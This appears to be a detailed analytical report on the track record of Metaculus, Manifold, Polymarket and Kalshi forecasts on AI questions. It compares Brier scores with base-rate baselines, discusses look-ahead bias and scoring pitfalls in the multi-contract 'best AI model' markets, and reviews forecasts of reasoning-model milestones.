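The scores on the April page imply that the crowd averaged about 0.15 on the 18 AI questions outside the narrower category, compared with 0.234 on the 46 inside it. The wider set better measures the platform's whole AI record, but for a new question in the narrower category, there was good reason to expect a score closer to 0.234.

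The second reason came from a simulation in which Metaculus staff assumed that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, so that a question with an average forecast of 30% had a 30% chance of resolving yes. They repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions and scored the forecasts against them. Even under this assumption, the forecasts scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real result was therefore compatible with perfect calibration, they argued, so nobody could conclude from it that the crowd was near chance.

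The simulation is good evidence that a score of 0.207 doesn't indicate poor calibration. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the crowd was near chance, because a crowd that always forecast the base rate would pass the same test without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. With a base rate of 36.5%, that crowd's simulated scores would centre on 0.232, which would also be its actual score.

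The dispute was about discrimination, so the better test is whether the crowd beat a forecaster who knew only the base rate. Metaculus compared its scores with those from always predicting 50% and from guessing at random, which are easier to beat. If the 64 questions had the same 36.5% base rate as the narrower category, the Community Prediction's skill score against that baseline was about 0.11 and the Metaculus Prediction's was about 0.22.

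An advantage of 0.11 is small enough for luck to matter. For example, if a perfectly calibrated crowd gave each of 64 independent questions either a 30% or a 70% chance, its expected score would be 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. The gap between the real crowd's 0.207 and the base rate's 0.232 is about as large as that standard deviation.

### A baseline available at the time

Since nobody knew the base rate in advance, a fairer opponent would have used only the questions that had already resolved when a new one opened. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do this:

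Forecast = (1 + earlier questions that resolved yes) ÷ (2 + all earlier resolved questions)

If 3 of 10 earlier questions in the same categories had resolved yes, the rule gives the next one a 4 in 12 chance, or 33%. With no earlier questions, it gives 50%. These are the Brier scores for the rule and for Metaculus' aggregates in April 2023, averaged over each question's life:

| Category | Resolved questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Rule of succession |
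|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.248 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.200 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 | 0.144 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.248 |
| All subjects | 1,735 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.247 |

Some questions belong to more than one category. The scores for the rule exclude questions that Metaculus published in groups, so they cover 56 of the 64 AI questions and 1,372 of the 1,735 questions on all subjects.

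The rule did little better than always predicting 50%, and in the narrower AI category it did worse. Past base rates were a poor guide to new AI questions, so judging the crowd against a base rate nobody could have known is a little harsh. The Community Prediction did about 15% better than the rule on AI questions, and the Metaculus Prediction did 35% better.

A more elaborate version of the rule began with the same forecast and moved steadily towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer, as the closing date approached, because an event that hasn't happened yet becomes less likely as the deadline gets closer. This version scored 0.285 on AI questions, worse than the simple rule. However, on the seven questions of the ambiguity series it scored 0.048, better than the Community Prediction's 0.203. The Community Prediction also did worse than the simple rule on both of the small series in the table.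 Seven questions are too few to establish a pattern, but the Community Prediction's overall advantage didn't hold in every series.

The April page also had scores for the forecasts in place 10% of the way through each question's life. On AI questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.226 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, both better than the rule's 0.248. This comparison matters because the rule used only information from before the question opened, while an all-times score gives the crowd credit for later news. The Community Prediction's advantage over the rule was more than a third smaller at this early point than in the all-times scores.

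"Near chance" was a fair description of the Community Prediction in the narrower category, where it was level with the base rate. It was too harsh for the wider set, and wrong for the Metaculus Prediction, which had a clear advantage over every simple baseline. But even on the wider set, the crowd showed only a little skill. Its Brier score of 0.210 is what someone would get by giving the correct answer a 54% chance every time, compared with 64% for the crowd's score on all subjects. The real forecasts varied more, and a score of 0.210 can combine confident successes with confident mistakes.

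Metaculus warned that a good score over such varied questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. It said that a crowd that is wrong about something fundamental, such as access to hardware, may also be wrong about when more advanced AI will arrive. Brier scores don't show whether a crowd expected too much progress or too little. Charles Dillon studied this in 2021, and Prieto later did so as part of an analysis of the Open Philanthropy questions.

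### Scores since 2023

The May 2023 reply gives the most recent score found for Metaculus's AI questions alone. Metaculus has studied forecasting accuracy a good deal since then, but much of that work, including a series of analyses between October 2024 and May 2026, measures how well AI systems forecast events in general, not how well people forecast AI.

Recent scores for the whole platform don't show how accurate the crowd now is on AI questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares three language models with the Metaculus crowd, gives the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. On 414 questions that it labels "clean", the crowd scored 0.100 and the best model scored 0.212. The difference between 0.084 and the crowd's earlier AI score of 0.207 is not evidence that it became much better at forecasting AI, because the crowd already scored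 0.092 on all subjects at resolution in 2023, when its score on AI was more than twice as high.

The Metaculus Prediction, which has the better record on yes-or-no AI questions, has been retired. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, users can now view it only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. The FAQ's accuracy scores, 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction, still date from 2021 and cover all subjects. Someone who opens an AI question today will normally see the Community Prediction, so its score of 0.207 is more relevant to them than the Metaculus Prediction's 0.182, though it may no longer be accurate.

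A new calculation would include far more resolved questions. In March 2023, the "Artificial intelligence" category had 199 questions of all formats, excluding those in question groups, and only 50 had resolved. The long-running question on when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 opened two days after that count.

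## Manifold's record on AI markets

Because anyone can open a market on Manifold, the site has thousands of resolved AI questions, compared with the 64 yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' reply. The most detailed analysis of Manifold's AI markets found that prices were a little more accurate than the base rate three days after opening and much more accurate three days before resolution. But a reader pointed out a flaw in how the analysis selected markets, and its author decided to withdraw it.

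### Scores for AI markets

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (Expertium, 2026) analyzes Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, excluding annulled ones. The pseudonymous author had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, download the markets, then removed those that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders, about a third of the total. The analysis uses each remaining market's price three days after it opened, halfway between its opening and its resolution, and three days before it resolved.

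Expertium calculated skill scores for the 100 topic tags with the most markets on Manifold. A skill score measures how much better forecasts were than always predicting the base rate. The "ai" tag has 4,215 markets, of which 31.8% resolved yes, so always predicting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.217. The tag's early skill score of 0.165 therefore corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.18.

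The table shows skill scores for AI topics and two others, with the Brier scores they imply in brackets:

| Tag | Markets | Base rate | Three days after opening | Midpoint | Three days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 (0.18) | 0.312 (0.15) | 0.637 (0.08) |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 (0.16) | 0.403 (0.14) | 0.671 (0.08) |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 (0.17) | 0.402 (0.13) | 0.683 (0.07) |
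| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 (0.20) | 0.295 (0.16) | 0.631 (0.09) |
| AI impacts | 393 | 30.5% | 0.127 (0.19) | 0.308 (0.15) | 0.587 (0.09) |
| Large language models | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 (0.20) | 0.323 (0.15) | 0.667 (0.07) |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 (0.16) | 0.275 (0.13) | 0.656 (0.06) |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 (0.17) | 0.382 (0.14) | 0.671 (0.08) |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41.3% | 0.169 (0.20) | 0.287 (0.17) | 0.517 (0.12) |

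AI ranks 42nd of the 100 topics on early skill, just behind sports and well behind US politics, which ranks 12th. By three days before resolution, AI has nearly caught up with politics and is far ahead of sports. This is probably because the result of a match is still uncertain three days beforehand, while many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. If a company hasn't announced a model three days before the deadline, traders can be fairly sure it won't do so in time.

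The early scores aren't directly comparable across topics, because three days is a much larger share of the life of a market on next week's match than of one on next year's models. The topics also overlap. If every OpenAI market also had the AI tag, the other 2,901 AI markets would have an early skill score of only about 0.13.

ChatGPT ranks third on early skill and AI safety ranks 80th, a gap that Expertium called a mystery. Different base rates explain part of it. The two topics have almost the same early Brier scores, 0.161 and 0.164, so their prices were about equally close to the outcomes. But fewer than a quarter of the AI safety markets resolved yes, and someone who knew the exact share could have scored 0.184 by using it as the forecast for every market. The equivalent score for ChatGPT was 0.232, which left traders much more room to improve on it.

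"Technical AI timelines" is probably the closest of these topics to questions about what AI systems will be able to do. Its skill scores are slightly lower than those for AI as a whole at all three moments.

### Early prices that were too high

Across all topics, the average price three days after opening was about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved yes. The gap was about 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before resolution. Early prices were too high at every level of probability.

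Expertium didn't know why prices were too high. One likely cause is that early prices cluster around 50%, although only about 36% of markets resolved yes. If a market has barely moved from 50% and is no more likely than others to resolve yes, its price is about 14 points too high. But this can't explain why prices of 80% or 90% were also too high.

Another cause is a large group of unusual markets on one topic, which Expertium suspected accounted for a good part of the overall bias. Manifold users created 6,082 markets under the tag for New Year's resolutions for 2024, and only 16.3% of them resolved yes. Early prices on these markets had a Brier score of 0.174, worse than the 0.136 from always predicting the base rate. That gap implies a calibration error of at least 0.038, which means that prices were typically at least 19 points away from the true frequency.

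Other evidence also suggests that Manifold's prices have been too high. In an earlier debate about the site, a critic and a frequent user who defended it agreed that it had a historical bias towards yes. The defender had recalculated the site's calibration, weighting prices by how long they lasted. He found the bias over the site's whole history, but only noise in the most recent months of data. Expertium's figures pool markets from different years, so they don't show whether the bias has continued.

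A bias across all topics may not apply to markets on AI capabilities. Expertium reported no separate bias for AI, and a tag with 4,215 markets covers company announcements and laws as well as benchmark scores. On a capability market, "yes" usually means that AI progressed quickly. If progress is faster than traders expect, many of these markets will resolve yes after trading at low prices, even on a site where prices are usually too high. One surprising result can also settle several markets at once. For example, a score of 80% on Humanity's Last Exam would resolve all three thresholds in Manifold's market on the exam to yes, including the one traders gave an 18% chance.

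Even if the full 8-point bias applied to AI markets, it would explain little of the error in early prices. Subtracting 8 points from every price would improve the Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064, from 0.181 to 0.175. The bias would matter more to someone reading a single price, because a price of 40% would correspond to a 32% chance.

### The look-ahead problem

A commenter objected that Expertium had filtered the markets using information nobody had when the forecasts were made, a problem known as *look-ahead bias*. Three days after a market opens, traders don't know whether it will last a full week or how many people will eventually trade on it.

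The seven-day filter could by itself make the markets look biased toward yes. Suppose 100 markets are open after three days, all priced at 40%, and 40 of them will resolve yes, so the prices are perfectly calibrated. If ten of the events happen before the first week ends, those markets resolve early and the filter removes them. Of the remaining 90, 30 resolve yes, or 33%, so the 40% price looks 7 points too high.

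The effect of removing short-lived markets depends on the type of question. Markets on a match next Saturday are removed whichever team wins, so this needn't skew the sample towards yes or no. But a question such as whether OpenAI will release a model by December can resolve yes on any day, and usually resolves no only at the deadline. Questions like this are common in AI, and removing the short-lived ones removes mostly yes answers.

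The filter on traders, by contrast, probably makes Manifold look more accurate than it would to someone browsing new markets. It leaves out markets that never attract a third trader, which are likely to have some of the worst prices.

Expertium accepted the objection and planned to redo the analysis using each market's scheduled closing date, without the filter on traders. This was impossible because Manifold overwrites the scheduled date when a market resolves early. Expertium then said the post would return to draft because it was "surprisingly difficult" to avoid look-ahead bias while using the same markets at all three moments. No revised version seems to have appeared.

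The seven-day filter probably distorts the skill scores less than it distorts the bias estimate. In the example above, the filter creates an apparent bias of 7 points but lowers the skill score only from 0 to −0.02. AI's place near the middle of the table is fairly credible because every topic went through the same filters, although they may have removed more markets from some topics than from others. The 8-point bias estimate is much less reliable because the filter could have produced a large part of it.

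If a market can resolve early, nobody can know in advance when it is three days from resolution, and changing the filters wouldn't fix this problem with the three-day scores. The AI score of 0.08 reflects how much traders had learned by then, so people shouldn't expect the same accuracy from an open market.

### Trading volume and distant deadlines

Expertium also compared markets by trading volume. Prices in the least traded markets were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. Accuracy improved with volume up to about 10,000 mana, with most of the improvement in the first 1,000, and then levelled off or got worse.

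Election topics had above-average skill scores, which counts against Opus 5's suggestion that the busiest markets were on hard-to-predict subjects such as elections. A commenter suggested instead that people trade more on fun markets and that these are less predictable. This has some support, since markets tagged "fun" had a skill score of 0.398 three days before resolution, compared with 0.637 for AI markets.

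The results for volume also have a look-ahead problem, because Expertium used each market's final trading volume. A market might have 200 mana of trades when its early price is recorded and 20,000 by the time it resolves. Expertium would count it as a high-volume market, even though the early price came from very little trading.

Manifold's *Calibration* reports that, in the site's own data, calibration stops improving once a market has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. It gives an overall Brier score of 0.174 but no separate figure for AI. Manifold calculates the score from a sample of about 90,000 trades on resolved yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders, so it also selects markets by a trader count that wasn't known in advance.

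The score also weights prices by trade rather than by how long each price lasted. Manifold takes the average of the price before and after each trade. If one trader pushed a price from 50% to 90% by mistake and another pushed it back a minute later, the sample could include two forecasts of 70%, even though the market spent almost all day at 50%. Manifold therefore warns that its markets may be more accurate than the score suggests.

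Early prices were least useful on long-running markets, and AI questions often have deadlines years away. Three days after opening, prices on markets that took about a year to resolve were essentially no more informative than the base rate. Traders have little incentive to correct these prices because they may have to tie up their mana for a year to make a small profit.

Three days before resolution, the pattern was reversed, and the longest markets had the best skill scores. Expertium found this hard to explain. A simple explanation is that a year-long market is more than 99% over by then and most of the relevant news is out, while an eight-day market still has more than a third of its time left.

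### Manifold and Metaculus on the same questions

Manifold's AI markets have a midpoint Brier score of 0.15, and the Metaculus crowd has a score of 0.207. Lower is better, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different questions and evaluation times. A fair comparison needs the same questions on both sites over the same period.

Early in Manifold's history, a Metaculus employee compared the two sites on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions that an automated account had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. He scored both sites over the period when both versions of a question were open. Metaculus's Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.107 for Manifold, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. Metaculus was also ahead in all 100,000 bootstrap samples.

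The test assumes the questions are independent, but they probably weren't, because many were about the war in Ukraine. The account's operator chose questions he found interesting, mostly about the war or from Metaculus' effective altruism category, so the result is only weak evidence about AI questions in particular. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on these questions, and some of the Manifold markets may have had fewer than ten trades.

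Still, Manifold traders could have looked up the Metaculus forecast and bet on it whenever the two sites disagreed. The gap shows they weren't doing this consistently at the time. The employee noted that a program could easily do it, so the gap may not have lasted.

The larger set of matched markets is on Brier.fyi, which succeeded Calibration City and hosts wasabipesto's comparison of 931 markets from all four platforms. Those markets cover at most 465 questions, because each question needs a market on at least two platforms. According to *Project Themis* (wasabipesto, 2023), the documentation for the site's code, a person matches the markets by hand. Two markets count as equivalent if the differences in their criteria would change the probability by no more than 1%.

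This standard is hard for AI questions to meet. For example, a market on whether OpenAI would "announce" GPT-5 and one on whether it would "broadly release" the model might not meet the standard. If a platform has several versions of a question, wasabipesto picks one by its volume, number of traders or duration. On Manifold, where users often duplicate each other's markets, the chosen version is probably more accurate than a typical one.

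Manifold did poorly in the comparison. Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, wrote that he was "slightly peeved" at how low it ranked and hoped the result would prompt the company to find out why. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, while Metaculus was best on scientific topics.

The results wasabipesto announced didn't include a separate score for AI. Ryan Kidd, one of the project's donors, had asked for a way to track forecasts about AI capabilities and companies, and wasabipesto replied that AI would be one of the site's main subjects. Both thought that accuracy on resolved markets might be a poor guide to accuracy on the most important AI questions, which have much longer horizons. A separate project, Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but its developers were still checking the data for errors and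 had no results yet.

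## Polymarket and Kalshi on AI, and the monthly "best AI model" markets

Researchers have scored Polymarket and Kalshi on subjects such as politics, sports and cryptocurrency, but nobody seems to have published an accuracy score for either platform on AI questions alone. The clearest evidence on AI comes from monthly markets where people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month.

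### Accuracy by subject

The Kalshi scores by subject given earlier come from Le, whose full dataset has 353 million trades on 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on the two platforms. Le sorted the Kalshi trades by subject, by the time left before the market closed and by the size of the trade, and left out prices below 5 cents or above 95. This produced 216 groups. For each one, Le estimated how often events happened at a given price, using this formula:

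Log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 0.85 for 70% and −0.85 for 30%. The intercept, a, measures any general lean towards yes or no. The slope, b, introduced earlier, is above 1 when prices are too close to 50%. Kalshi's political markets had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before closing. If the intercept is zero, an event priced at 70 cents at that point has log-odds of 0.85 × 1.83, or 1.55, which is about an 83% chance.

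These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

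More than a month before resolution, prices were too close to 50% in every subject except entertainment. Political prices had this problem at almost every time horizon. Le suggests that traders with strong and opposing convictions keep prices near 50%, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

Political prices were also too cautious on Polymarket, where the average slope was 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto. However, the effect of time to closing was less consistent there. More than a month before closing, the political slope was only 1.08.

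Large bets didn't make prices more accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket the difference was smaller, and it could be noise after Le accounted for correlation between trades in the same market.

Le doesn't put AI markets in their own category. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other", together with celebrity events and memes. "Other" contains 42.5% of the platform's markets, and Le didn't estimate slopes for it. On Kalshi, the six subjects cover all 210,608 markets in the data, so any AI markets must be in one of the six.

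There is little reason to think AI markets behave like any of these subjects. When Le left out one subject and used the rest to predict its slopes, the predictions were poor. Slopes can also vary widely within a subject. Between one and three hours before closing, Kalshi's political markets had an overall slope of 0.93, which looks slightly overconfident. But the slope was 1.81 for markets on the Electoral College and 1.08 for those on the Trump administration, and a small group on the Biden administration had a negative slope. A single slope for AI markets on benchmark scores, product launches and new laws could be just as misleading.

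*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares real-money prices with rival forecasts of the 2024 US elections. In the last month of the presidential race, the average daily Brier score in the seven battleground states ranged from 0.084 to 0.250 on Polymarket and from 0.094 to 0.281 on Kalshi. Kalshi beat both poll-based models in every state, and Polymarket beat Kalshi. But Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little trading, were less accurate.

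Polymarket was less accurate than a group of selected forecasters on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares Polymarket with Good Judgment's Superforecasters, who are chosen for their strong records. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Good Judgment sells its Superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but both sides forecast the same meetings.

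Sports prices look almost perfectly calibrated in Le's data, but *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) reports two systematic biases in 23 million Kalshi trades on who would win a match. Prices on a subject can look well calibrated on average and still be wrong in predictable ways.

*Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 one day before resolution for markets on all subjects. The closest category to AI, science and technology, had only 163 markets, too few for a reliable score.

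The magazine Asterisk (2026) published an analysis by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus that included AI markets but didn't score them separately. He examined Polymarket and Kalshi markets from January 2024 to early March 2026 and kept 6,797 that he thought could be useful to people other than gamblers. Markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but he found no significant relationship between volume and accuracy in shorter markets.

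### How the "best AI model" markets work

Polymarket's monthly question is "Which company has the best AI model?" Each company has its own yes-or-no contract, and only one company can win. The markets can open months before the deadline. Polymarket opened *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2025) more than eight months ahead.

"Best" means first place on the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the ones they prefer. Arena calculates each model's score from these votes. Its leaderboards for other tasks, such as coding, don't count here.

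Arena can adjust its scores for features such as length and formatting, which may sway voters regardless of an answer's quality. This adjustment, called *style control*, is on by default, but Polymarket's main series uses the scores without it, so a trader who doesn't change the leaderboard's setting may see the wrong ranking. Polymarket has also run a series with style control on. That series drew $854,000 in February 2026, according to Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?*, compared with $22.5 million for the main one.

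Until at least March 2026, the company with the highest score at noon Eastern Time on the last day of the month won, and ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically. By June, Polymarket had switched to the leaderboard's rank. It now breaks ties by unrounded score, and uses alphabetical order only if those scores are also equal.

Kalshi asks which *model* will be first, so a trader who expects Anthropic to win has to choose among its models. Under the rules for December 2026, Kalshi also breaks ties by score, then number of votes, then release date, and it checks the leaderboard two hours earlier than Polymarket, so a new leader could appear between the two checks. The contracts therefore differ too much to compare the two platforms' accuracy directly.

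An analysis in Asterisk argues that Arena's votes aren't a credible measure of which AI is best, and that the markets are of little use to anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation. This matters less if the aim is only to score forecasters, since the markets resolve on Arena's public ranking. But a good record here would show only that traders can predict Arena's votes, not that they can predict what AI systems will be able to do.

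### Fifteen months of results

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the results from August 2025 to October 2026. DeFi Rate promotes prediction market apps, but it takes its figures from the platforms' own data feeds. The table also gives the favourite's price on an earlier date for the months where copies of market pages show it. Few of those dates are exactly a month or a week before the deadline.

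| Month | Favourite beforehand | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | Google | $7.5m | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| September 2025 | – | Google | $2.9m | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| October 2025 | – | Google | $4.7m | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 | – | Google | $7.5m | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | – | Google | $36.3m | Gemini 3 Pro |
| January 2026 | – | Google | $29.0m | Gemini 3 Pro |
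| February 2026 | – | Anthropic | $22.5m | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | Google, 79% (January) | Anthropic | $16.2m | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic | $21.1m | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, 99% (26 May) | Anthropic | $11.9m | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, 76% (26 May) | Anthropic | $22.3m | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, 84% (mid-June) | Anthropic | $8.2m | None of those listed |
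| August 2026 | Anthropic, 97% (16 August) | Anthropic | $3.3m | Claude Opus 5 Max |
| September 2026 | – | Anthropic | $4.2m | None of those listed |
| October 2026 | – | Google | $4.2m | None of those listed |

The favourite won in four of the five months for which an earlier price is available. This is weak evidence of skill because all four wins came during Anthropic's eight-month run. The lead changed only twice in the whole period, in February and October 2026. Someone who always named the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months.

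Prices also become easier to get right as the deadline approaches, because traders can see the leaderboard and other models have less time to overtake the leader. Polymarket's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026?* had Anthropic at 72.4% in mid-May. Struct's *Will Z.ai have the best AI model at the end of March 2026?*, which also lists prices for other months, had it at 76% on 26 May, and Struct had it at 89% on 12 June. The July price comes from Polymarket and the August price from Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August 2026?*.

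Much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether a rival will release a new model in time, which an insider might know. Drew reported on well-timed bets on an OpenAI release in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

Traders have also been too optimistic about a new release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists one trader who held more than 1,300 Yes shares bought at 52 cents each. Traders had therefore given OpenAI about even odds at some point, but Google won.

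On Kalshi, none of the listed models won in July, September or October 2026. Anthropic won on Polymarket in July and September, so a trader who picked the right company in those months could still have lost on every Kalshi contract.

The 15 Polymarket markets drew about $202 million in total, and Kalshi's drew about $12 million. Asterisk counted only $25 million on markets about which lab would have the top model. Polymarket's series had passed $110 million by the end of February 2026, so Asterisk's count probably left out most of the series.

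A market can have a large trading total even when traders put little money into working out who would win. About half of the $29.0 million traded in Polymarket's January 2026 market went on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and Mistral, a French AI developer, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?*. Google won, but its contract attracted only $1.7 million. In December 2025, Microsoft had the most heavily traded contract, at $8.7 million, although its price was 0.1%, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?*.

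One possible reason is that traders buy No shares in companies with almost no chance, for a tiny but nearly certain return. In February, when the lead changed from Google to Anthropic, those two companies had the most heavily traded contracts, according to Accrue. A score that weights contracts by volume could therefore give half its weight to near-certain outcomes in one month and much less in another.

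### One event scored as eleven questions

The market for March 2026 shows how splitting one event into many contracts can make a poor forecast look accurate. In a January copy of Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*, Google was at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5%, Anthropic at 3.6%, DeepSeek at 3% and Alibaba at 1%. Five other companies were each below 1%.

Anthropic won, although traders had put its chance at about 1 in 28 and heavily favoured another company. Yet if we score the 11 contracts separately, treating each price below 1% as 0.5%, the average Brier score is 0.143. That looks much better than the score from always forecasting 50%, and better than the Metaculus crowd's 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions.

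| Forecast for each company | Brier score if Google wins | Brier score if Anthropic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's January prices | 0.005 | 0.143 |
| The same chance for all 11 (9.1%) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 50% for every contract | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The average is low because nine of the 11 contracts were on companies that traders thought unlikely to win and that did lose. The contracts on Google and Anthropic account for 99% of the total squared error, but the calculation divides that error by 11. Adding ten more companies with no chance of winning would cut the score to about 0.075 without improving the forecast.

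As in the earlier example with ten companies, giving each company the same chance is a fairer comparison than giving each one 50%. The equal-chance forecast would have scored 0.083, so the January prices have a skill score of −0.72, which means they were much less accurate than that forecast.

Averaging over several months can hide this. Suppose traders quoted the January prices in two months, and Google won one while Anthropic won the other. The average Brier score would be 0.074, less than a third of the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But that would be only about 10% better than the score from giving every company the same chance, and the 79% favourite would have won only half the time.

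The score also depends on which contracts an analyst includes. Polymarket's March market had 14 placeholder contracts, with names such as "Company A", for companies it might add later. Accrue shows them at 50%, although nobody had traded them. Scoring them as real forecasts would raise the average from 0.143 to 0.203.

Excluding prices below 5% or above 95%, as Le did for trades, would leave only Google, xAI and OpenAI and give a score of 0.213. This would remove many of the easy contracts, but also Anthropic's, on which the traders made their largest error.

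One solution is to treat the whole market as a single question and add up the squared errors instead of averaging them, so that adding companies with no chance of winning doesn't improve the traders' score. On this scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, the January prices score 1.57, and giving each company the same chance scores 0.91.

This problem probably affects many published scores for real-money markets, since elections and awards also have one winner and many losers. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* found that election markets had extremely low Brier scores but larger calibration errors, because many of their contracts were priced close to 0 or 1. Basketball markets had worse Brier scores but were well calibrated.

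The March result doesn't show that 79% was an unreasonable price in January, because a favourite at that price should lose about one time in five. Over the 15 months of results, the company that led at the end of one month also won two months later in 10 of 13 cases, or 77%. Traders in January couldn't have known that figure, but their price was close to it.

Correcting the price with Le's slopes would have made the forecast worse. More than a month before closing, Polymarket's slopes were between 1.07 and 1.34 in the three subjects Le measured. Applying these slopes to Google's 79%, without the intercepts, would have raised it to between 81% and 85%.

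The January prices also came after only about $254,000 of trading, less than 2% of the market's final $16.2 million. A study that sorted markets by final volume, as Expertium's did, would count this market as heavily traded. When Accrue recorded the prices shortly before the deadline, Anthropic was at 99.5% and every other company was at 0.1%, and the average Brier score was about 0.000003.

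## Forecasts of reasoning-model milestones in 2024 and 2025

People who bet on Arena's monthly winner can watch the ranking while they trade, but forecasters have less information when they predict whether AI will do something for the first time. Two announcements surprised many of them. In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, with a score on a hard mathematics benchmark that many people hadn't expected from any model before the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each reported a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a result that Manifold's traders had given less than a 50% chance.

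### The o3 announcement

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best models before o3 solved 2% of them. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives o3's score as 24%. The survey for that paper had been collecting forecasts for the end of 2025 for only about three weeks when OpenAI announced o3. The model's score already exceeded the median of the forecasts submitted before the announcement.

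Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked the same question, and at one point the median was 14%. Only five people had forecast, so the median is weak evidence of what a large crowd would have said.

The 24% is Binksmith and colleagues' estimate of what o3 would have scored under the survey's rules, which didn't let an AI system use more computing power than a human's wages for the same work would buy. They estimated the score because o3's costs were uncertain.

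Expectations then rose a long way. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which had only 14 traders, replaced an earlier market whose ranges had turned out to be too low. At one point, its traders gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%, including a 38% chance to a score of at least 65%, and only a 6% chance to one below 35%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a much lower score, about 40%, for its new model, GPT-5.2.

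QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

The o3 announcement also affected forecasts about programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and solutions are tested automatically. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues didn't accept that figure because it counted the best of five attempts, and a programmer fixing a bug usually can't check five solutions against the hidden tests. The best score they accepted rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and reached 70% by May 2025. A question about passing 70% could therefore have resolved months earlier if its rules had allowed the best of five attempts.

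For SWE-bench Verified, the median Metaculus forecast for the end of 2025 was 77.3%, from four forecasters. That was much closer to what models could already do than the FrontierMath forecast was. SWE-bench Verified is less useful now, and Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, rated it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

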